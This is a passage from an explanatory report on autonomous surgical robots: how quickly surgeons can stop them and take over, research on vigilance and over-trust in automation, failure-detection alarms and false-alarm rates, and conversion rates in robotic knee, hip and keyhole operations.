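The designers could save time without making the needle faster. The version that took only one image finished in about six and a half minutes, so taking new images and replanning probably accounted for much of the difference. The imaging and computing take only about 0.35 seconds each time. Most of the delay comes from moving the arm between its camera and cutting positions. Kilmer and colleagues suggest mounting the camera on another arm to avoid this.

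### Seconds to stop, minutes to regain control

Stopping an arm takes a fraction of a second, but resuming the operation can take minutes. In Ge and colleagues' system, the stopped arms hold their position with the motors on, and the tool drifts no more than 0.014 millimetres.

In an open operation like the one Kilmer and colleagues imitated, the surgeon can reach the kidney as soon as the robot's arms are out of the way. In keyhole surgery, the arms are attached to tubes in the patient's body, and the team has to detach them first (undocking). Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues (2026) warn in *When seconds matter* that the attached robot and the surgeon's distance from the patient can delay life-saving treatment if the team is unprepared.

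*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* reports times from simulated emergencies in which the patient needed heart massage. Undocking took an average of 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with another system. Over three rounds of training, teams cut their average time to start resuscitation from 58.2 to 31.8 seconds. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a series of 20 simulations in which practice cut the time taken to convert to open surgery by 55.2 per cent.

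Returning control to the same robot may not be any faster. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* reports that the team had to recalibrate or reposition the humanoid robot five times during two operations on pigs. Each pause lasted more than three minutes, though neither operation needed conversion.

Whether the patient can wait that long depends on the fault. When the vacuum cup lost its grip on a phantom, a person could put it back and let the robot continue. A patient's kidney would be without blood during the pause, but a short delay might do little harm. If the robot stops before its first cut, the patient can usually wait longer.

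Surgeons interviewed for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* said they have to respond to bleeding within seconds. One described moving straight to the bleeding point and holding it with the robot. A surgeon can do that quickly in teleoperation because they already control the instruments. If an autonomous robot cuts a vessel and then stops, the patient keeps bleeding until someone presses on the vessel or closes it.

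For a fault like that, the surgeon needs working control within seconds, which a stop button does not provide. If the surgeon has to undock the robot to regain control, 20 seconds may pass before anyone can begin to reach the bleeding point by hand. The kidney robot has not yet been tested this way because its phantoms do not bleed. Kilmer and colleagues plan to move on to live pigs and to improve how the robot handles bleeding.

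## Will the surgeon notice the fault in time?

A surgeon teleoperating a robot can notice a fault by comparing what the instrument does with what they meant it to do. A surgeon supervising an autonomous robot has to spot a mistake in movements generated by software, perhaps after a long stretch in which nothing went wrong. Psychologists have studied people doing this kind of monitoring for decades, though mostly in front of dials and screens or in cars.

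### How watching affects attention

In 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment modelled on the work of radar operators. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and reported its rare double steps. They watched for two hours and missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call the ability to stay alert for a rare signal "vigilance".

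Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. She pointed out that engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. An alarm does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails.

Half an hour is longer than most autonomous robots have worked in experiments. The robot that removed rabbits' appendixes needed less than a minute each time, and the kidney-tumour robot needed about 12 minutes. But vigilance can fall much faster if the signal is hard to see. In *Visual sustained attention* (1983), Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang found a decline within minutes when they blurred the images. Smoke, blood or a smeared lens can also blur a surgeon's view.

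Even an alert surgeon can miss a fault by trusting the robot too much. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the evidence, found that people check an automated system less when they have other work to do at the same time. A supervising surgeon usually has other work, such as talking to the anaesthetist or preparing the next step. The review also found that people miss faults the system fails to report and follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and novices make these errors, and practice alone does not prevent them.

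In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all the patients expected the surgeon to be in the room and to intervene if necessary, even if the robot did the operating. Among other things, they brought up surgeons' overreliance on the robot.

People who watch instead of acting can also lose track of the situation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people solve navigation problems with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. People who had left everything to the computer took longer to decide what to do. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. People who had kept part of the decision lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from active to passive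 work.

The surgical robot SRT-H, for example, places six clips and makes two cuts in a fixed order. A surgeon who takes over halfway has to know which tube the robot has already clipped and how many clips are on it. A surgeon who watched instead of placing the clips might have to look again to find out.

Approving every cut keeps the supervisor of the kidney-tumour robot more active. Supervisors rejected roughly one plan in five, so they had good reason to look closely. If a better robot produced one bad plan in a thousand, approval could become a habit, and the supervisor would face much the same task as Mackworth's volunteers.

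### What drivers can and can't tell us

Researchers have measured takeovers far more often with self-driving cars than with surgical robots. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 drivers in a simulator that steered itself at motorway speed and asked them from time to time to take back control. The median takeover took about 4.6 seconds, rising to about 6.1 seconds when the drivers had another task. The quickest took about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26.

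These drivers were in no danger, so they could take their time, and most people respond faster in an emergency. But the car had prompted them to take over, so they didn't have to notice a fault themselves.

The effect of a second task and the wide variation between people probably apply to surgery too. A safety margin based on the average supervisor would be too short for about half of supervisors. The number of seconds applies less well, because a driver who grabs the wheel has control of the car immediately, while a surgeon may have to undock the robot first. But a surgical robot can often simply stop where it is, unlike a car on a motorway.

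### Few tests with surgeons

Few experiments appear to have directly measured whether, and when, surgeons watching a robot operate notice its mistakes. Research on autonomous surgical assistants has mostly measured other things.

*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 experiments with robots that help a surgeon during keyhole operations. About 70 per cent of the robots moved the camera, and the rest did jobs such as holding tissue or sucking away blood. The experimenters typically reported how long the task took, how comfortable the surgeon was and how hard the work felt. Many found that the robot reduced the surgeon's workload, but a lower workload doesn't show whether the surgeon would have caught the robot's mistakes.

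The review left out robots that carry out whole procedures alone, so it could have missed some supervision experiments. It also shows how often researchers ignore the human side, as Colan and colleagues rejected 41 of the 96 articles they read in full for not reporting on human factors.

A more recent experiment did count interventions. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, two surgeons operated in vivo while a robot controlled the camera view. A urologist with 27 years of experience finished in 16.2 minutes and never had to correct the view by hand. A surgeon with five years of experience took 35.4 minutes and corrected it four times.

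These results don't show that experienced surgeons need to intervene less, because there was only one surgeon at each level, and the experienced one worked in a standard way that matched what the robot had learned. Both surgeons were also operating at the time, so a poor view immediately got in their way, which is a signal that a surgeon who is only supervising doesn't get.

Experience can also affect when a supervisor steps in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring four unfamiliar tunnels, and novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they made that decision. Giving a robot more time is sensible in a tunnel if it usually recovers on its own, but riskier when it is holding scissors next to an artery.

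Testing whether surgeons notice faults is hard, because only the first staged fault surprises them. After that, they know what the experiment is about and watch more closely than they would in an ordinary week. To study a fault that occurs once in a hundred operations, researchers would need a long run of faultless operations before each staged fault. They would get about one useful measurement per surgeon, so they would need many surgeons.

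### When surgeons follow wrong guidance

A surgeon holding the instrument can still miss an error in the information they rely on. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) carries a February 2026 Reuters investigation into the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi is not a robot and does not move the instruments. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, added machine-learning software that identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points.

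In roughly the three years before that change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people by November 2025. In most of these cases, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for instruments inside the patient's head. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

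Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. A lawyer for one told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not review those records or verify the allegations. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use.

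The rise in reports doesn't prove that the AI made the system worse. The counts cover periods of different lengths and aren't adjusted for the number of operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and it warns that reports often lack detail and can't establish blame on their own.

If the allegations are true, though, they involve the second kind of over-trust that Parasuraman and Manzey identified, acting on wrong advice. Such an error would also be hard for any supervisor to notice, because the surgeon uses navigation when bone hides the artery and so cannot check the screen against the artery itself.

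### Faults that do not show

An autonomous robot can fail in the same way. If a bone-milling robot's registration slips by a few millimetres, it can follow its plan exactly and still cut in the wrong place. A display that relies on the same registration would show the tool in its planned position.

Two other faults of this kind are a cut into a hidden tumour, which only pathology reveals, and the wrong position record in the mouse experiment. Supervisors would not have caught either one by watching the tissue more closely, because neither was visible there. They would have needed a second source of information, such as an ultrasound image of the tumour or a separate measurement of the rig's position.

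### Robots that request help

If software monitors the robot and alerts the surgeon when trouble seems likely, the surgeon no longer has to watch every movement for a rare mistake.

In *A confidence-based supervised-autonomous control strategy for robotic vaginal cuff closure* (2021), Kam, Saeidi and colleagues had their robot, STAR, sew synthetic models of the top of the vagina, which surgeons close after removing the womb. The software estimated the chance that each stitch would succeed. If the estimate was high, STAR sewed by itself. Otherwise it asked for help, and a person could adjust the position of the stitch. STAR placed 85.4 per cent of stitches accurately without help and 98.1 per cent with the requests for help, which required about 25 per cent more human intervention.

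A robot's "confidence" is a number that software calculates, and it is only as informative as the data behind it. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing*, calculate it from whether the camera can see markers on the instrument and the practice tissue:

confidence = α ÷ (α + β)

Here α grows each time the camera sees at least one marker, and β grows each time it sees none. The robot follows the surgeon's hand when confidence is low and leads more when it is high. This works well for deciding how far to rely on the camera. But confidence would stay high even if the robot was about to stitch the wrong tissue, as long as it had a perfect view of its markers.

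Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, used disagreement between models instead. Their robot pulls tissue into a chosen shape. They trained five copies of a neural network from different random starting points, and each copy outputs a next movement. The robot makes the average of the five movements, and the software calculates how far the five lie from that average.

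The disagreement usually dropped more sharply at the start of runs that went on to succeed. This drop was more useful for predicting failure than the amount of disagreement, which was a poor guide. Thompson and colleagues therefore set the software to call a person if the disagreement over the gripper's position or rotation did not drop far enough. The person then finished the task by teleoperation.

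Researchers tested the system in 40 runs on chicken and beef. The robot would have failed in 21 of them without help, partly because the researchers included awkward grasps and shapes unlike those in its training.

| What triggered a request | Failures caught | Needless requests in good runs | Share of requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over position | 19 of 21 | 4 of 19 | 83% |
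| Disagreement over rotation | 19 of 21 | 8 of 19 | 70% |
| Either of them | 20 of 21 | 9 of 19 | 69% |

Using position alone, the system missed only two failures and cut the failure rate from 52.5 per cent to 5 per cent. The request also came at the start of the run, before the robot had done much to the tissue, which is a great advantage over an alarm that sounds in the middle of a cut.

The results were less impressive when failures were rarer. In a two-arm task, the robot would have failed without help in only one of ten runs. The position trigger set off seven requests for help, six of them unnecessary. The rotation trigger set off one, in the run that needed it, but a single failure is too little evidence that this trigger is reliable.

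### Detecting a fault as it happens

Models can also agree on a wrong answer, for instance when the camera freezes and they all receive the same outdated image. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) avoid this by checking what happens after the robot receives a command.

One fault-detection system uses a model trained on recordings of successful work, from which it learned how the camera image normally changes after a given movement. During a task, the software compares the real image with the expected one and sets off an alarm if the difference is large. Because the model learns only from successes, nobody has to predict every way the robot might fail.

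The software sets its alarm threshold at the highest score recorded in 19 further successful runs. If a new successful run is like the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee doesn't cover a patient whose tissue looks or moves differently, who could set off many more false alarms.

Huang and colleagues tested the system on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones across four tasks, two in simulation and two with a real robot and synthetic tissue. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the system detected 95.6 per cent of the failures and gave false alarms in 2.5 per cent of the successful runs. An adapted version of Thompson and colleagues' method detected 32.2 per cent of the failures with the same rate of false alarms, and missed all 10 camera freezes and all 20 cases in which a needle slipped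 in the gripper.

The camera's position made a large difference. With a fixed camera that showed the whole workspace, the new system detected only 46.2 per cent of failures. That is a serious weakness for keyhole surgery, where SRT-H's wrist cameras, for example, are too bulky to fit through the ports. Researchers would have to test the system with an endoscope to find out which result is closer to its performance in keyhole surgery.

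The fault detector did better on faults the researchers caused deliberately than on the robot's own mistakes. Using the wrist camera, it caught 98.7 per cent of the deliberate faults and 87.8 per cent of the robot's own mistakes. Using the fixed camera, it caught only 20 per cent of those mistakes.

Even correct alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after the fault began. The delay varied from 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera to 3.44 seconds when a needle started in an unfamiliar position. If the kidney-tumour robot had an alarm with the average delay, its cutting needle could travel about 2 millimetres before the alarm sounded and another 2 while a quick supervisor reacted, using up 4 of the 6 millimetres of margin. With the longest delay, the needle would cross the whole margin before the alarm sounded.

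### Predicting failure inside a vein

An alarm before the failure would give the surgeon more time. Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access*, tried to build one for a robot that steers a wire and a catheter through the veins of the head. Doctors use this route to place electrodes next to the part of the brain that controls movement, without opening the skull.

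The researchers trained the robot's controller in simulation and split the route into two tasks. Task A runs from the jugular vein in the neck, past several junctions, to the large vein along the top of the brain. Task B follows that vein to its highest point. They tested the controller on both tasks, using the anatomy it was trained on and a second one that was not part of its training.

At each step, a separate neural network estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next 20 steps. Its inputs are the position of the wire's tip, the change since the previous step, the target, the last command and a measure of how far the run has progressed. If the estimate reaches 50 per cent, a warning appears.

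| Simulated test | Failed runs | Failures predicted | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, training anatomy | 36 of 250 | 36 | 5 of 214 |
| Task B, training anatomy | 4 of 250 | 4 | 2 of 246 |
| Task A, new anatomy | 145 of 250 | 144 | 7 of 105 |
| Task B, new anatomy | 21 of 250 | 21 | 2 of 229 |

The network missed one failure in 206. The median warning came 22 to 27 steps, or about 2.9 to 3.6 seconds, before the failure. That would be enough time for a supervisor who is already watching and has a hand on the control, but it is less than the median time drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study took to resume control when nothing was urgent.

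However, a run counted as a failure whenever the wire did not reach the target, for example because time ran out after about a minute. Robertshaw and colleagues did not measure how hard the wire pressed on the vein or whether the vein would have torn, so their results do not show that the network could warn a surgeon three seconds before an injury. If the measure of progress reflects elapsed time, the network could also have predicted some failures just because a run had gone on too long, since successful runs took only 10 to 13 seconds on average.

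The team then ran the system 20 times on printed plastic models of the veins, using a real wire under X-ray. The robot reached the target in 14 runs. The estimated risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs. In those of Task A, the average estimate was above the 50 per cent threshold for much of the later part of the run. In those of Task B, it climbed to about 40 to 60 per cent. Robertshaw and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for these runs, but it must have been far higher than in simulation.

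The team suspects that the real wire moved differently from the simulated one. Friction against the hard plastic was much stronger than in the controller's training, and the robot was slower. A real vein would differ from both the plastic and the simulation, so the network would need recalibrating before anyone could rely on its warnings. The researchers also programmed the robot to pull the wire back when the risk stayed high, but did not test whether this made the procedure safer.

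### When most alarms are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare enough. Suppose a robot fails in 1 per cent of runs, and its detector catches 99 per cent of failures but also gives an alarm in 10 per cent of successful runs. In 10,000 runs, the detector catches 99 of the 100 failures and gives 990 false alarms in the 9,900 successful runs. Only 99 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real.

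The table shows the share of alarms that would be real at other failure rates, if the detector still catches 99 per cent of failures.

| False-alarm rate | Robot fails in 10% of runs | Robot fails in 1% | Robot fails in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 9% | 1% |
| 2% | 85% | 33% | 5% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A detector that works well in the laboratory can produce mostly false alarms in the hospital if the robot fails less often there. In Thompson and colleagues' study, 83 per cent of the position trigger's requests were necessary. The share was that high because the robot would have failed in more than half the runs. With a robot that failed in 1 per cent of runs, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make only about 4 per cent of requests necessary. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the robot's failure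 rate, so a more reliable robot needs a detector with a lower false-alarm rate.

People respond less often to an alarm they have learned not to trust. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), most volunteers responded to an alarm about as often as it was true. A surgeon who did the same with an alarm that was right 9 per cent of the time would ignore about 90 of its 99 correct warnings. The volunteers had a competing task, and a surgeon would probably be more careful. But a surgeon who supervised 200 operations a year, with one run in each, would get about 20 false alarms and 2 real ones. After a few months, the surgeon could get into the habit of glancing quickly and pressing "continue".

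The alarm can still be useful. In this example, the team is interrupted unnecessarily ten times for each failure the alarm catches. That is well worth it if an interruption means looking at the screen for five seconds and the failure is a cut artery. It is less worthwhile if the robot has to stop while the kidney is without blood, or if stopping leaves a needle in the brain.

To set their threshold, Thompson and colleagues add the number of missed failures to the number of false alarms, weighting each false alarm by the chance that it causes a failure elsewhere, for instance by distracting a surgeon who is responsible for a second patient. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review of human factors in bowel examinations, warns that poorly integrated AI can add to a doctor's mental load and create new ways to make errors.

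A detector with few false alarms may instead lead the surgeon to stop watching and wait for the alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a surgeon notices 80 of 100 faults without an alarm, but with one notices only 10 per cent of the faults it misses. If the alarm catches 95.6 per cent of faults, as Huang and colleagues' detector did with the wrist camera, about 4 in 100 go unnoticed instead of 20. If it catches 46.2 per cent, as their detector did with the fixed camera, about 48 go unnoticed, and patients would be safer without the alarm.

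Surgeons could better judge whether they would notice a fault in time if they knew which faults an alarm can't detect. Marano and colleagues recommend that every automated function come with a statement of the conditions it needs, its uncertainty, its failure modes and its plan for handing over control. The statement for a camera-based detector should list faults hidden beneath the tissue, because the surgeon is also least likely to see those.

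It is still unclear whether warnings help in practice. Robertshaw and colleagues propose comparing operators who work alone, operators who receive warnings, and a system that responds automatically. If the operators were surgeons and the faults were rare, the comparison would also begin to show how many faults surgeons notice without help.

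## What has happened when surgeons took over in real operations?

Surgeons have been finishing operations for autonomous robots since the 1990s, mainly in hip and knee replacements. The first of these robots, ROBODOC, assisted in a human hip replacement in 1992. TSolution One, the level 3 bone-milling robot, is a later version of ROBODOC.

No autonomous robot has a comparable record in soft tissue. The closest evidence comes from teleoperated keyhole robots, which surgeons sometimes have to remove quickly to reach a bleeding patient.

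### How a robot mills a knee

Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017), a team in Singapore, describe the operation in *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Before the operation, the surgeon chooses the size and position of the implant on a 3D model made from a CT scan. This takes 15 to 20 minutes.
2. In the operating room, the surgeon opens the knee and pins the thigh bone and shin bone to a frame attached to the robot. Probes on the bones detect any movement.
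3. For registration, the surgeon touches about 70 points on the two bones with a digitising probe, and the software matches them to the scan. If the points fit badly, the robot rejects them and the surgeon has to repeat some or all of them.
4. The robot checks that its arm can reach everything it has to cut.
5. The robot mills both bones along the planned path, while water cools the cutter and washes away debris. The surgeon watches, with a manual override button to stop the cutter.
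6. The surgeon adjusts the ligaments and fits the implant by hand.

If a bone moves during milling, the robot pauses by itself. But it can't distinguish bone from tendon, so the surgeon has to hold soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the cutter in time.

### How often the robot did not finish

The highest rate of aborted robotic procedures in a general group of patients comes from South Korea, where Chun and colleagues (2011) reviewed 100 consecutive joint replacements planned for ROBODOC. Surgeons had aborted 22, all but one of them knee replacements. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) breaks these down by stage. Surgeons aborted two during planning, five after the patient was anaesthetised, five after exposing the joint, and ten after milling had begun.

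Only those last ten were takeovers from a robot that had started cutting. Surgeons took over in about 11 per cent of the 88 operations that got as far as milling. Chun and colleagues gave the total number of operations as 100, and Nogalo and colleagues calculate their percentages from the same total. However, Nogalo and colleagues also list the study as covering 62 patients, which would put the overall abort rate at 35 per cent.

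Other hospitals had fewer conversions. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* (Netravali, Shen and colleagues, 2013) reports that surgeons in Frankfurt converted five of the first 100 ROBODOC knee operations to manual surgery because of technical problems. With CASPAR, a similar German robot, surgeons converted one of 70 knee operations after a faulty registration marker prevented the robot from finishing the thigh bone. In a randomised trial, Liow's team aborted three of 31 robotic knee operations, one because of a motor error and two because the robot calculated that the shin bone was out of its reach.

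*Evidence for robots* (Shenoy and Nathwani, 2017) describes a trial by Honl and colleagues in which the robotic system failed in 18 per cent of attempted hip replacements and surgeons did those operations by hand.

The most difficult patients had haemophilia, a disorder in which repeated bleeding can destroy a joint. *Mid-to Long-Term Survival of Total Knee Arthroplasty in Hemophilic Arthropathy* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports ten aborted ROBODOC operations. In six, the bone was so deformed that the points the surgeon needed to touch for registration no longer existed. In the other four, the tendon below the kneecap blocked the cutter. Surgeons also abandoned two operations in which a computer only guided their hand tools, again because registration failed.

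| Robot and patients | Operations | Not finished by the robot | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASPAR, knees | 70 | 1 | 1% |
| ROBODOC, first knees in Frankfurt | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| TSolution One, knees in a US trial | 115 | 8 | 7% |
| ROBODOC, knees in Singapore | 31 | 3 | 10% |
| ROBODOC, hips in Honl's trial | 74 | 13 | 18% |
| ROBODOC, joints in South Korea | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| ROBODOC, knees with haemophilia | 42 | 10 | 24% |

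The 42 in the last row is an estimate, the sum of the ten aborted operations and the 32 knees that Bae and colleagues list as robotic. Some of these patients may also be in Chun's series, because the two papers share authors.

The rates differ partly because hospitals counted differently. Chun's figure includes operations called off before the patient reached the operating room, and Honl's covers system failures. Experience and the choice of patients also affect the rates.

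Some studies also leave failures out of their results. *Early experiences with robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty* (2014), also from Singapore, excluded two of its 27 patients because the robot had technical problems during surgery. It reports that the robot aligned the leg to within 3 degrees of the target, but this result covers only the operations the robot completed, and a patient deciding whether to have the operation would also want to know what happened to the other two.

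### Are current robots better?

The best recent figure comes from the trial that led to TSolution One's US clearance for knee surgery. THINK Surgical, which makes the robot, funded the trial. Surgeons operated on 115 patients from 2017 to 2018. The surgeons had practised on cadavers but had never used the robot on a patient's knee.

The robot did not complete eight of the operations. In three it never started, once because someone accidentally shut it off and twice because it failed the reach check. In the other five, it milled the thigh bone but not all of the shin bone. Surgeons cut the whole shin bone by hand in three of these, and in the other two they finished a cut the robot had started.

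None of the 115 patients had any of the serious injuries on the trial's list, such as a torn ligament, a fracture or damage to a nerve or blood vessel. The trial excluded people with severe deformities or earlier open surgery on the knee, so its figure of 7 per cent may be too low for patients in general.

A newer autonomous robot, CUVIS Joint, lets the surgeon change the plan during the operation, which could prevent some conversions, since Liow and colleagues blamed them partly on the older robot's inflexibility. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026) followed its first 60 knees at a hospital in Seoul in *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?* The surgeon needed 39 operations to reach a steady speed, but the implants were accurately placed from the start. The study doesn't report a conversion rate. *Robotic systems in total knee arthroplasty*, a 2022 review,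 reports conversion rates of 1 to 22 per cent across the literature, with the upper end no lower than Chun's 2011 result.

Nogalo and colleagues found aborted operations with autonomous robots but none with robots that the surgeon guides by hand. That may overstate the difference, because they left out partial knee replacements. Netravali and colleagues describe a partial knee replacement with the hand-guided Mako in which registration failed and the surgeon converted.

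Surgeons have also taken over from robots during hip replacements. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* analyses 521 reports to the FDA from 2017 to 2021, probably mostly about hand-guided robots. In 71 of the reports, surgeons switched to manual technique. The delays mentioned in reports averaged 17.9 minutes, and none exceeded an hour. No team had to cancel an operation. The reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't include operations that went well.

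### Why bone makes takeover easier

A surgeon who stops a milling robot usually has time to think, much more than one dealing with a bleeding artery or a kidney without blood. Clamps hold the bone in place, and a half-finished cut does not get worse. In a knee replacement, though, the surgeon often stops the blood flow to the leg with a tourniquet, and surgeons commonly try to release it within about two hours. Liow's team had it on for 91 minutes on average once they were used to the robot, which would leave about half an hour to deal with a problem.

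The surgeon can also finish the work with ordinary tools. Surgeons were cutting knees with saws and metal guides long before ROBODOC, and those tools can still work when the robot's registration fails because they don't depend on it. In some microsurgery, however, a surgeon cannot do the robot's job by hand.

Converting to manual surgery still depends on having the right equipment ready. When Bae and colleagues abandoned the robot, they completed the operation with an implant of a different brand from those loaded in its software. With a milling robot, hospitals know the implant size in advance, so they can save money by preparing fewer trays of hand instruments. But they would then no longer have the full manual set ready, which was part of what made conversion work.

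### When stopping did not prevent harm

Netravali and colleagues describe the Frankfurt conversions as successful, but they don't say how the five patients did afterwards. Three of the four authors, including Netravali, worked for ROBODOC's maker at the time.

Liow and colleagues were more open about their failures. In one operation, after they abandoned the robot, the shin implant ended up too far to one side, and surgeons had to replace it 20 months later. This case shows that a surgeon can take over in plenty of time and still do the rest of the operation badly, but the trial had only three aborted operations, so it does not establish how common such errors are.

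The surgeon also can't put back bone that the robot should not have removed. Shenoy and Nathwani cite a study by Schulz and colleagues, who found technical complications in nine of 97 ROBODOC hip replacements (9.3 per cent). Some were delays in which the robot stopped milling and the team had to repeat the registration. Others left the surgeon with damage to repair, including cracks in the thigh bone, a defect milled into the bony point where the hip muscles attach, and a damaged socket.

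Soft tissue was at risk too. In their review, Nogalo and colleagues list seven injuries among 82 knees in two trials of autonomous robots, including one ruptured and two scraped tendons below the kneecap, and one injury among 111 knees in a study of a hand-guided robot. These rates are probably too high because they include only studies that reported an injury, which leaves out, for example, a trial with 975 ROBODOC knees. Nogalo and colleagues don't say how many of the injuries the cutter caused, or whether anyone tried to stop it.

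In Honl's trial, eight of the 61 patients whose hip operations were completed by the robot needed or were due for another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, compared with none of the 78 who had manual surgery. The robot had cut the bone as planned, and leg lengths were better matched in the robotic group than in the manual group. Nothing had prompted the surgeons to take over, so a count of conversions to manual surgery would miss these patients.

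### Getting a keyhole robot out of the way

In keyhole surgery, the robot's arms are in the surgeon's way until the team detaches them from the ports, the tubes through which the instruments enter the body. A surgeon at a da Vinci console also isn't wearing the sterile gown and gloves needed to touch the patient's insides.

Suppose a large blood vessel tears during a teleoperated operation and the surgeon cannot repair it with the robot. An emergency conversion then goes roughly as follows:

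1. The surgeon presses on the vessel with an instrument that is already inside, or packs gauze against it, and tells the team to convert. The anaesthetist calls for blood and a nurse opens the tray of instruments for open surgery.
2. The assistant at the bedside removes the instruments that aren't controlling the bleeding. If one is gripping tissue, someone has to open its jaws first. On a da Vinci that has stopped responding, staff can do this with a manual release tool.
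3. Staff detach the arms from the ports and move the robot back. One arm may stay attached for longer so that it can keep pressing on the vessel.
4. Meanwhile, the surgeon leaves the console and puts on a gown and gloves. An assistant with enough training can begin the incision.
5. Once the patient is open, someone presses on the vessel by hand. The team removes the last arm and the surgeon repairs the damage.

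The averages of 20.8 and 41.0 seconds from the simulated cardiac arrests cover only the undocking, and they come from teams taking part in an exercise. Staff seldom time real emergencies to the second because they have more urgent work to do.

Pressing on a bleeding vessel at the start can prevent most of the blood loss. As a rough estimate, if the vessel bleeds half a litre a minute, the patient loses about 170 millilitres during a 20.8-second undocking and about 340 during one of 41.0 seconds. If gowning and opening the abdomen took another two minutes, the patient would lose another litre, out of the roughly five in an adult's body. Practising the undocking might save 20 seconds, or about 170 millilitres of blood.

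### How often surgeons convert, and why

Surgeons convert keyhole operations more often because of the patient than because the robot has broken. For example, the patient may have a bulky tumour or scar tissue that hides the anatomy.

Two large trials in rectal cancer give an idea of how often surgeons convert to open surgery. Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues (2017) compared robotic surgery with ordinary keyhole surgery in the ROLARR trial. Surgeons converted in 19 of 236 robotic operations (8.1 per cent) and 28 of 230 keyhole ones (12.2 per cent), a difference that could have been due to chance. In the Chinese REAL trial, Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2022) reported conversion in 10 of 586 robotic operations (1.7 per cent) and 23 of 585 keyhole ones (3.9 per cent).

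Breakdowns that force a conversion are much rarer. *Robotic Equipment Malfunction During Robotic Prostatectomy* (Lavery, Thaly and colleagues, 2008) covers 8,240 robotic prostate operations at 11 institutions. The equipment failed critically in 34 of them. In 24 cases, the team found the failure before starting and cancelled the operation. In the other ten, or about one in 800 operations, surgeons had to convert, eight times to open surgery and twice to ordinary keyhole surgery.

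Better software for autonomous robots would not remove the first kind of conversion. Some patients' anatomy would make keyhole surgery unsafe even if the robot never made a mistake, and someone would have to perform open surgery instead.

### Planned and emergency conversions

A surgeon who converts early because the operation is not progressing can do so while the patient is stable, but one who converts because of bleeding has to work quickly on a patient who is already in danger.

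Halls, Cipriani and colleagues (2018) examined this difference in 2,861 keyhole liver operations, done without an autonomous robot. Patients did worse when the surgeon converted because of an event such as bleeding than when the surgeon converted because of what was found inside the patient. The emergency itself explains part of this, since a patient with a torn major vessel would be worse off than one without, even if both conversions went equally well. The comparison therefore can't show how much harm the delay or the switch caused.

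In *Conversion to Thoracotomy During Thoracoscopic vs Robotic Lobectomy* (2022), Servais, Miller and colleagues studied more than 27,000 keyhole operations to remove a lobe of a lung. Surgeons converted to open-chest surgery in 6.0 per cent of robotic operations and 11.0 per cent of those done with hand-held keyhole instruments. The robotic conversions were more likely to be emergencies and to follow an injury to a blood vessel, but patients had similar rates of death and major complications after either kind of conversion.

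That last result is encouraging because it suggests that having to remove a robot did not make emergencies much deadlier. But in these hospitals, a surgeon had been operating the robot from the start and probably had a trained assistant beside the patient.

### What malfunction reports show

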